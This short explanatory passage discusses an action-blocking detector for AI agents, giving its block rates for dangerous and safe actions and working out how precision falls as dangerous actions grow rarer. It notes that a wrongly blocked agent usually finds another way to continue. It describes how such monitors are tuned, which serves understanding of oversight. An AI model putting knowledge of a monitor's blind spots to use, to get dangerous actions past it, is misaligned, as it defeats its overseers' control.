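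Anthropic's detector blocked 83 per cent of dangerous actions and 0.4 per cent of safe ones. At those rates, about half of all blocks would be correct if one action in 200 were dangerous, but only about 2 per cent would be if one in 10,000 were. Anthropic can tolerate low precision because a wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way to continue, whereas a security analyst would have to read every false alert.
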